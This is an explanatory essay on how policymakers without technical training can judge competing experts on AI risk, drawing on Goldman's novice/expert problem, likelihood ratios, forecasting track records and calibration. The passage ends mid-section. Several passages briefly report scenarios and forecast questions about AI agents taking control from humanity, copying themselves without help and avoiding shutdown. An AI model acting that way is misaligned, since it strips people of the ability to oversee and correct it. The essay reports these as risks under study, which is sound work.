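# How Policymakers Without Technical Training Can Identify Reliable Experts on AI Risk

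## The problem of choosing between experts you cannot check

"AI risk" covers the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, from attacks on computer systems to the extinction of humanity. Legislators, ministers and officials must decide what to do about these harms, but few have the training to check technical claims about AI systems. They depend on advisers, who contradict one another. Because these policymakers cannot weigh the evidence directly, they have to judge the people who present it. Philosophers have worked on this problem since Plato, mostly with doctors, scientists and expert witnesses in mind. AI risk adds another difficulty, because some of the most important claims concern events that nobody has observed.

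The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and said that Anthropic and OpenAI, an earlier employer, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The technology writer Brian Merchant went further in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), telling readers flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race.

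Josh Marshall, founder and editor of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, spent that autumn publicly trying to work out whom to believe. He draws on years of study when he writes about American politics or history. But in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published on the site on 17 September, he wrote that he lacks such qualifications on AI, and that the most he can do is frame the questions and point to knowledgeable, good-faith voices.

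Three weeks later a friend sent Marshall a report on existential risk from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long-standing ties to the US government. He described reading it in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* on 8 October. He liked its proposals, which were essentially to make sure that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them widely, and to give publicly accountable institutions a say. But the long first part was full of decision trees, definitions and assumptions that he did not understand. The notes overwhelmingly cited Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, and the institutes that have grown up around their ideas. Two days earlier, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Marshall had described a circle of "rationalists", effective altruists and longtermists, overlapping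 movements that take a strong interest in the far future and in how humanity might end. He trusts neither their values nor their reasoning, so the notes made him doubt the report. But he had nobody to put in their place, and wrote that he didn't "know who the reliable narrators are".

Marshall may be wrong about those authors. We cannot tell from the notes alone, because a young field in which a few people did the early work would produce much the same notes whether that work was good or bad. Either way, he is an able and experienced reader who could not tell how far to trust a serious document.

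### Goldman's problem and his five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard statement of this problem in *Experts* (2001), where he called it the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice has to decide whether one of them deserves more trust, and on what grounds. The novice has no opinions of his own in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them as a test. Goldman also assumes that time, cost or ability will keep him a novice until the decision is due, which fairly describes a legislator who has to vote next month.

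Scientists who size up a colleague have an easier job, because they can compare the colleague's claims with what they already know. Goldman likens the novice instead to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was really there and how good each witness's eyesight is. The hope is that something similar works for experts. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman grants that the novice usually lacks them. He replies that the novice may still have reasons of a different sort, namely reasons to think that this expert has good reasons, or better ones than her rival has. He names five places to look for them:

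- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- agreement from other people who claim expertise in the subject;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who assess the expertise of others, including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' past track records.

Goldman did not present the list as complete. He thought track records might be the best of the five, and he called his overall conclusion mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Later writers have extended the list and raised doubts about it. Clark points out in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* that many of these checks demand inside knowledge that a novice lacks. To catch a scientist quoting only the convenient data, for example, one has to know what data the scientist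 left out. Clark also notes that most people do not have time for the checks.

Policymakers would find it hard to avoid choosing between advisers altogether. Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism's growing problem with expertise*, a project by the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time, finds that reporters constantly face Goldman's problem but seldom name it. The philosopher Alfred Moore told Time that "there are no shortcuts" and that a journalist who decides whom to interview and whom to quote first is already acting as a meta-expert, like it or not. The same is true of a clerk who draws up a list of witnesses for a parliamentary committee.

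### Experts, novices and cues

Goldman distinguishes two easily confused senses of "expert", the objective and the reputational. An objective expert in a domain holds many more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do. She must also have a substantial body of true beliefs in absolute terms and the skill to apply it to new questions. A reputational expert is anyone widely believed to be an objective expert. The two groups overlap, but Grundmann observes in *Experts* that unrecognised geniuses are experts only in the objective sense and charlatans only in the reputational sense.

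Grundmann refines the definition with several test cases. Someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything makes few mistakes but is not an expert. Max knows no advanced mathematics but gives excellent answers by passing every question to a brilliant friend. He is not an expert either, because the competence is his friend's. Grundmann therefore defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is sufficiently competent as a result.

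The requirement that an expert reach a sufficient level of competence matters a good deal for AI risk. Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who knew more about phrenology than anyone but was never an expert on personality, because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Goldman's weak sense of "expert" includes such people. It covers anyone who knows a field's arguments and literature thoroughly but may be largely wrong about its main questions. Someone can be an expert on the debate about AI catastrophe in this weak sense while it remains open whether anyone is an expert on AI catastrophe in the strong sense.

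A novice is a person who cannot judge the technical claims at issue, however able or senior they are in other matters. Grundmann notes that expertise always belongs to a specific domain, so everyone is a novice about most things. A machine-learning researcher, for example, can be a novice about export law.

A cue is an observable feature of an adviser that a novice might take as a sign of reliability, such as a professorship, a confident manner, a record of correct forecasts or a lack of shares in AI companies. Marshall used several. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he cited reputation, recommending Marcus, a critic of AI, to readers as "highly respected". On the afternoon of 8 October, hours after writing that he knew of no reliable narrator, he thought he might have found one in David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI.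 Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* gives his reasons. Robinson had spent three years at the company and had led the team that documents its models and their safety risks. He did not seem to come from the circle that Marshall distrusts. He had also changed his mind, having joined as a sceptic of both AI triumphalism and AI doom and left unable to rule out the arguments for catastrophe. Marshall then questioned his choice, because a person can absorb many of a workplace's assumptions in three years.

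Like Robinson, Coxon had worked inside the leading companies and resigned with a public warning. Marshall gave his warning less credit, citing Coxon's early years among London's rationalists. A reader who cares more about technical training than background might well have ranked the two men the other way round, since Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist.

A reliable adviser must be competent enough to get the question right and honest enough to report what she believes. Some cues are evidence of competence and others of honesty. Clark describes two later lists of criteria that distinguish them. Elizabeth Anderson's has separate entries for expertise, honesty and responsible habits of forming beliefs, such as submitting work to peer review. Alexander Guerrero's separates a scientist's expertise from the scientist's sincerity. A novice who confuses the two will misread the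 evidence. Resigning from a well-paid job is some sign that a person means what he says, but very little sign that he is right. A long list of publications helps a novice judge an author's competence, but not whether the author is shading the truth for a sponsor. Bias is partly a problem of competence and partly one of honesty. Goldman remarks that interests can distort even a sincere expert's opinions, so an honest adviser may still lean towards whoever pays.

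### Four kinds of question about AI risk

If expertise belongs to specific domains, "expert on AI risk" is too broad to be much use. It covers at least four kinds of question: what AI systems do now, what they will do in a few years, how likely a catastrophe is over the coming decades, and what policy to adopt. These questions require different knowledge and differ in how soon anyone finds out whether an answer was right.

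Questions about present AI systems can be answered quickly. If an adviser says a model can break into a certain kind of software, testers can have it try and get a result within hours or weeks. People who do this work learn of their mistakes and can improve. Even a novice can sometimes see the outcome. In Goldman's example, someone who doesn't know how to repair a broken air-conditioning system can still tell when it is running again. The main obstacle with AI is access, because the companies control who may test a model before its release.

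Forecasts for the next few years take longer to check, but policymakers can eventually compare them with what happened. Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" when a novice cannot tell whether it is true and "exoteric" when a novice can, and he points out that the same claim can change from one to the other. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will know. A forecast about AI works in the same way if it has a date and a clear outcome, though many lack one or the other. Franzen reports an essay from September 2026 in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. The warning has a deadline, but because of the word "could", a year without such a takeover would not show that it was wrong.

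Forecasts of catastrophe over decades get no feedback, or none that arrives in time. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Nobody would be left to confirm that estimate if extinction happened, and survival would not refute it, since he can fairly say that his estimate made survival the likelier outcome. Advisers also have no earlier extinctions of this kind to learn from. A person may still reason about such events well or badly, and the novice has other cues to judge by, but there is no track record to check, which is the cue Goldman rated most highly.

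Policy questions involve matters that studying AI systems cannot settle. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but should not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A reader could accept every technical claim in the warning and still need to know about competition law and Chinese diplomacy before deciding what to do. Policy also depends on value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, which the Reuters Institute project argues no expert community can settle alone. Sometimes the policy question is easier than the technical one. Marshall thought safety-first regulation made sense whether the danger lies in the technology itself or only in reckless companies, so he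 could support it without deciding which experts on catastrophe were right.

An expert who is competent on one of these questions may not be competent on another. An engineer who measures what models do today finds out every week where she was wrong, but that work doesn't train her to estimate the odds of an event decades away. An adviser may also be more worried about one question than another. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the near-term danger seriously. He treats a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a fair example of what to fear if the laboratories carry on as they are, but he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Calling him "worried" or "unworried" would misrepresent his view. Robinson spent three years documenting OpenAI's models, which makes him a good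 witness on how the company handles safety now but gives a novice much less reason to rely on him about the chance of catastrophe. His proposal to regulate advanced AI somewhat as governments regulate nuclear power and aviation needs checking with people who know how those regimes work.

### How much a cue tells

Nearly every cue has something to be said for it, so the useful question is how much it tells. The likelihood ratio of a cue gives a measure. It is the share of reliable advisers who show the cue, divided by the share of unreliable advisers who show it:

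likelihood ratio = P(cue | reliable) ÷ P(cue | unreliable)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue is worthless, because reliable and unreliable advisers show it equally often. Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to ask how far an expert's belief in a hypothesis supports that hypothesis. Here it measures how far a cue supports trust in an adviser. After seeing the cue, a policymaker can update the odds that the adviser is reliable by multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio.

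Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a minister has 200 possible advisers, of whom 100 are reliable. Sixty of the reliable advisers and 50 of the unreliable ones have held a senior post at a famous institution. If the minister chooses at random from the 110 who have held such a post, the chance of getting a reliable adviser is about 55%, compared with 50% when choosing from all 200.

Suppose 60% of reliable advisers but only 15% of unreliable ones show another cue, perhaps a published list of correct and specific forecasts. The ratio is 60 ÷ 15, or 4. Of the 75 advisers who show this cue, 60 are reliable, or 80%. Reliable advisers show both cues equally often, so this cue is more useful only because fewer unreliable advisers show it. A novice can easily miss this. If he notices that most of the good experts he knows of hold senior posts, he still doesn't know how many unreliable experts hold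 them too.

The starting odds matter as much as the cue. If only one adviser in five is reliable, the strong cue raises the chance that an adviser is reliable from 20% to only 50%. Several weak cues can add up if each provides new information. Three such cues with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise a 50% chance to about 63%. But a chair, a prize and a seat on an advisory board may all result from one early success, in which case the second and third add little to the first.

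The same arithmetic shows that the passage of time will do little to settle the dispute over extinction. Say one adviser puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a novice initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, the second adviser will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the first 90%, a ratio of 1.11 in favour of the second. The novice should then be about 53% confident in the second adviser.

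Measuring a real ratio is much harder than inventing one. Someone has to establish which advisers proved reliable, using a standard other than the cue itself, and then count how many of the reliable and unreliable advisers showed the cue. This is feasible when the outcomes become known, as with tests of present systems and near-term forecasts. Nobody can sort advisers this way on the chance of catastrophe over decades, so a novice who applies a ratio to that question has to take it from another kind of question and assume that it carries over.

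## Track records: what past forecasts about AI say about an adviser

An adviser's track record consists of their past claims that were definite enough to check, and how those claims turned out. Goldman thought track records might be the best of his five sources of evidence, but a policymaker who relies on one assumes three things: that the adviser's checkable claims were right more often than other people's, that this reflects skill rather than luck, and that the skill carries over to the current question. For AI risk, the third assumption is the most problematic.

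### Compiling a fair record

Many forecasts about AI come from speeches, interviews and essays, and the choice of which ones to collect can decide how accurate the forecasters look. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. A policymaker who read only this list might conclude that the leaders of AI companies greatly exaggerate.

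Seven weeks later, the writer Benjamin Todd came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. The loudest predictions are probably among the most extreme, which would explain part of the difference. How the forecasts were graded explains more of it. Todd writes that a reader who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well, but this is a generous rule that lets a forecast take up to three times as long as promised.

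A complete list of past predictions is harder to distort than a selection. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades all of them. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades itself and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Half credit makes the most difference for the ten predictions made in 2025, which score 20% without it and 45% with it. Some of the misses were predictions that came true later. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were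 at the centre of American export controls.

A novice can't tell from a 57% hit rate, even an honest one, whether the authors forecast better than anyone else. They point out that a person who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would score well without providing any useful information. Hit rates are comparable only when people have answered the same questions at about the same time. Most of the useful evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where people do this.

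### Skill and luck

Suppose one adviser gets 70% of her forecasts right in the long run and another gets 80%. A novice who wants to tell them apart needs a surprisingly large number of resolved forecasts. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With those standards, the number needed from each adviser is roughly

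n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 represent the two standards, and the middle bracket measures how much the hit rates vary by chance. Detecting the gap therefore takes about 300 forecasts from each adviser. If the hit rates were 60% and 90%, about 30 each would be enough.

Hardly anyone in AI has a public record of 300 resolved forecasts. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), another online ledger, tracks 22 forecasts by the policy researcher Carl Shulman, 22 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI safety. If the 70% adviser and the 80% adviser had made 22 forecasts each, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one about 28% of the time. Small differences in skill are hard to detect even in professional tournaments. After a whole season of questions, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval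 Summer 2026 Results*, could not rule out chance as the explanation for ten professional forecasters' narrow lead over the ten best forecasting programs.

The formula also assumes that each forecast is a separate test, but forecasts about AI often overlap. Someone who expects fast progress will predict high scores in mathematics, programming and reading. If progress is fast, all three predictions come true for the same reason, so they count for little more than one success.

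Luck also misleads people who look for a good forecaster after the event. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, on average about one of them will get all ten right. That person's record would make a remarkable story for a journalist, but it would not be evidence of skill. The remedy is to choose the forecasters first and then see whether they keep doing well.

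Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers took this approach in a four-year experiment that began in 2011, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they picked the top 2% of their volunteers, who had consistently outperformed the rest, and put them in teams. These "superforecasters" won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Luck doesn't usually produce such consistent results, so some people are better than others at forecasting geopolitical and economic events. Most of the questions in the experiment were settled within a year or two.

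### When good records attract followers

Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer model in which track records mislead people even though everyone can see and assess them. Philosophers have tended to assume that track records would settle whom to trust under those conditions.

In the model, simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, given six possible values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some scientists more accurately than others. She then blends in the average opinion of the colleagues with the best track records. A scientist's track record is the average accuracy of her predictions about the next toss, and everybody can see it. Scientists differ in how much weight they give to these colleagues and in how many they consult, from the top 5% to the top half.

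Huang compared this with a version in which scientists rank one another but form their opinions alone. Over 100 rounds of that version, the highest-ranked scientists are increasingly those with the most accurate beliefs. When scientists also listen to their top-ranked colleagues, their beliefs are less accurate on average, and rank matches accuracy less closely.

In the early rounds, some scientists have good records simply because of lucky coin tosses. Others adopt their opinions, and the errors spread. Soon nearly everyone believes much the same thing, and nobody can use the records to tell good scientists from bad ones. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who puts the chance of heads at 70% and another who puts it at 72% will differ in average squared error by only 0.0004.

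Huang tried two fixes. In the first, the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anybody, which greatly improved accuracy. In the second, half of them chose at random whom to listen to, which helped less because they sometimes picked people with poor judgement. Neither is easy to do in practice, since decisions are often urgent and each scientist has good reason to prefer the colleagues with the best records.

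The model is very simple and contains no novices. Huang notes that a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, gives a much more optimistic result. A minister who follows the best forecaster doesn't make that forecaster's record less reliable. She can still go wrong indirectly, by relying on a field's opinion of its best forecasters after its members have spent years copying those who did well early. Huang's result gives her a reason to prefer long records to brilliant short ones, and to ask what each forecaster said before hearing the others' forecasts.

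### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test of whether forecasting skill carries over to AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group led by Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some due within two years and others about the year 2100. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

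By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how each group did. Four of the outcomes concerned AI's performance on hard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects; QuALITY, a reading comprehension test; and the Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

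| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the generalist superforecasters by more than the experts. On green technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

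Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely scores spread) and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than a policymaker could have gained by choosing the right group, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the current trend.

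The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not indicate whose long-run estimates to trust, although FRI had hoped it would.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is limited to the next few years. The correlations would look the same if skill extended further but skilled forecasters disagreed about AI. And 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak relationship. But ranking these participants by their results so far would give a policymaker no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried. Near-term questions are also a poor way to separate the two camps. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about what AI would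 do soon than about how dangerous it would become.

Participants had four months to debate and could earn money by persuading others, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

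Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more mundane reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that they forgot the details. Another had wanted calls instead of written comment threads. A better format might therefore have changed more minds.

### Who foresaw the speed of progress

Since the summer of 2025, FRI has run a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In an early report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) wrote that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems that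 each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the median expert was right to think this more likely than not, but still gave a 40% chance that it would not happen by 2040.

Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than company leaders'. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's forecasts with Amodei's statement in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That March, Anthropic gave the US government a more exact forecast, which Redwood Research quotes. The company expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology and engineering, in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast's target dates are now arriving, and a government that wants to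 grade it will need to decide what "most disciplines" means and ask people in those disciplines whether it came true.

In spring 2026 the panel's forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The measure is how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model at the time scored 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

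Todd's scorecard of October 2026 draws on the same panel, of which he is a member. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. His own forecasts were bolder than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the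 few to predict such progress. Gary Marcus, whom Marshall had recommended to his readers, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd chose the questions and graded himself, though he reports his failures freely. A more serious problem is that the exercise covers a single period in which AI moved quickly, so anyone who always answered "sooner" would look like a good forecaster. Results for earlier periods were different. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored forecasts that AI researchers had made six years before and concluded that they had got the pace of progress "just right". Still, the superforecasters' error is hard to attribute to chance, because they underestimated AI in 2022 and again in 2025, on different questions. They have also revised their views more than the experts have, and by May 2026 their median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms skilled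 professionals at nearly all non-physical work) was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. A poor record on AI therefore reflects a forecaster's past assumptions, and a policymaker should check whether the forecaster still holds them.

### Forecasting machines and forecasting people

The research group Epoch AI helped check another set of forecasts, by 421 people, for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some background in AI. Half of the 421 expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group predicted AI systems' test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were close on a set of machine-learning research tasks, somewhat too high on a programming test and 20 points too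 low on a hacking test.

Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

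Daniel Kokotajlo's record is also uneven. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI agents become able to take control from humanity. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen a boom in chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, a struggle between the United States and China over chips, and a shift from building bigger models to letting models work for longer in teams. He had also predicted that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026. Collier, who calls herself a moderate by instinct, found the essay frighteningly accurate.

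The essay was most wrong about people. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans into political camps, each with its own separate internet technology. That did not happen, and he now says he was probably wrong, though he remains unsure how large the effect of propaganda has been. He also expected new chip factories too soon. Because the essay's guesses are linked, they do not count as a long series of independent tests, and Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Still, he wrote his forecast when few others were predicting anything similar, and most advisers on AI cannot point to one as early and detailed.

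The psychology of expertise may explain why forecasters predict the behavior of machines better than that of societies. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (2024), a book chapter, gives three conditions under which experience produces real skill. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs tend to precede the same results. People must also get quick, accurate feedback and have long, structured practice.

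Test scores come close to meeting these conditions. They follow fairly steady trends, and new results appear every few weeks. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and that he misjudged how scores climb. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He learned from the results, corrected both mistakes by the end of that year, and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

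Questions about politics and markets are less regular, even when the answers arrive on time. The State of AI Report scored 75% on its forecasts of what companies would do and 38% on geopolitics, although it had graded only four geopolitical forecasts. Forecasts of catastrophe meet none of the three conditions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that nobody is sure which near-term events would show who is on the right track.

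### Does being right about speed show anything about danger?

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 forecast should make her believe *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he replied. The newer scenario covers fewer years but includes more unprecedented technological changes.

It helps to split the estimate in two. If only very powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe, then

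P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

A record of correctly predicting fast progress bears mainly on the first factor, the chance that powerful AI arrives, and can matter a lot over a short period. Suppose two advisers agree that powerful AI would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, but one puts the chance of its arrival within ten years at 60% and the other at 10%. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe in that decade are 12% and 2%, and the adviser with the better record on speed deserves more attention. That record matters much less when advisers agree that powerful AI is coming but disagree about what happens next.

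In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to the tournament, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. In that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI was getting from policymakers and the public, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

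The concerned group put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes that powerful, which is roughly 23% for the concerned and 0.13% for the sceptics. The division is only approximate because the forecasts are medians, but nearly all of the disagreement is clearly about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe. The groups differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would go far beyond human ability.

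The record of forecasts about the speed of AI progress does weaken one of the sceptics' reasons. FRI noticed that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which may also explain the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI. A policymaker has reason to trust a very low estimate less if it rests on that assumption. But the assumption worked well for most of the tournament's other questions. Its failure on AI test scores doesn't particularly support the concerned group's 20% estimate, because that estimate depends on claims about the goals of future AI systems and how governments will respond, which can't be checked against test scores.

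The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would shift their estimates. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory did, and the concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, their forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair.

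## Calibration and confidence: whether stated certainty can be trusted

Advisers on AI express how certain they are as well as what they think. Merchant, for example, flatly ruled out extinction by AI, while Hubinger gave a probability for it. People who know a subject often have good reason to sound sure of it, but an adviser who knows little can easily sound sure too, so a novice who takes certainty as a sign of knowledge may be misled.

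### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An adviser is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Accuracy, or how close the stated probabilities come to the outcomes, depends on both.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. For N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

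Brier score = Σ(p − o)² ÷ N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three advisers forecast which of ten AI systems will fail a safety test, and seven fail.

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that fail, 20% for the other three | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 | 0.019 |

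The first adviser is overconfident and does no better than someone who always says 50%. The second is perfectly calibrated, but she gives all ten systems the same probability, so she can't help an official decide which ones to keep off the market. The third separates the failures from the rest. Her calibration is slightly off, since everything she put at 90% happened and nothing she put at 20% did, but this makes her forecasts only slightly less accurate.

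The score can be split to show the two skills separately:

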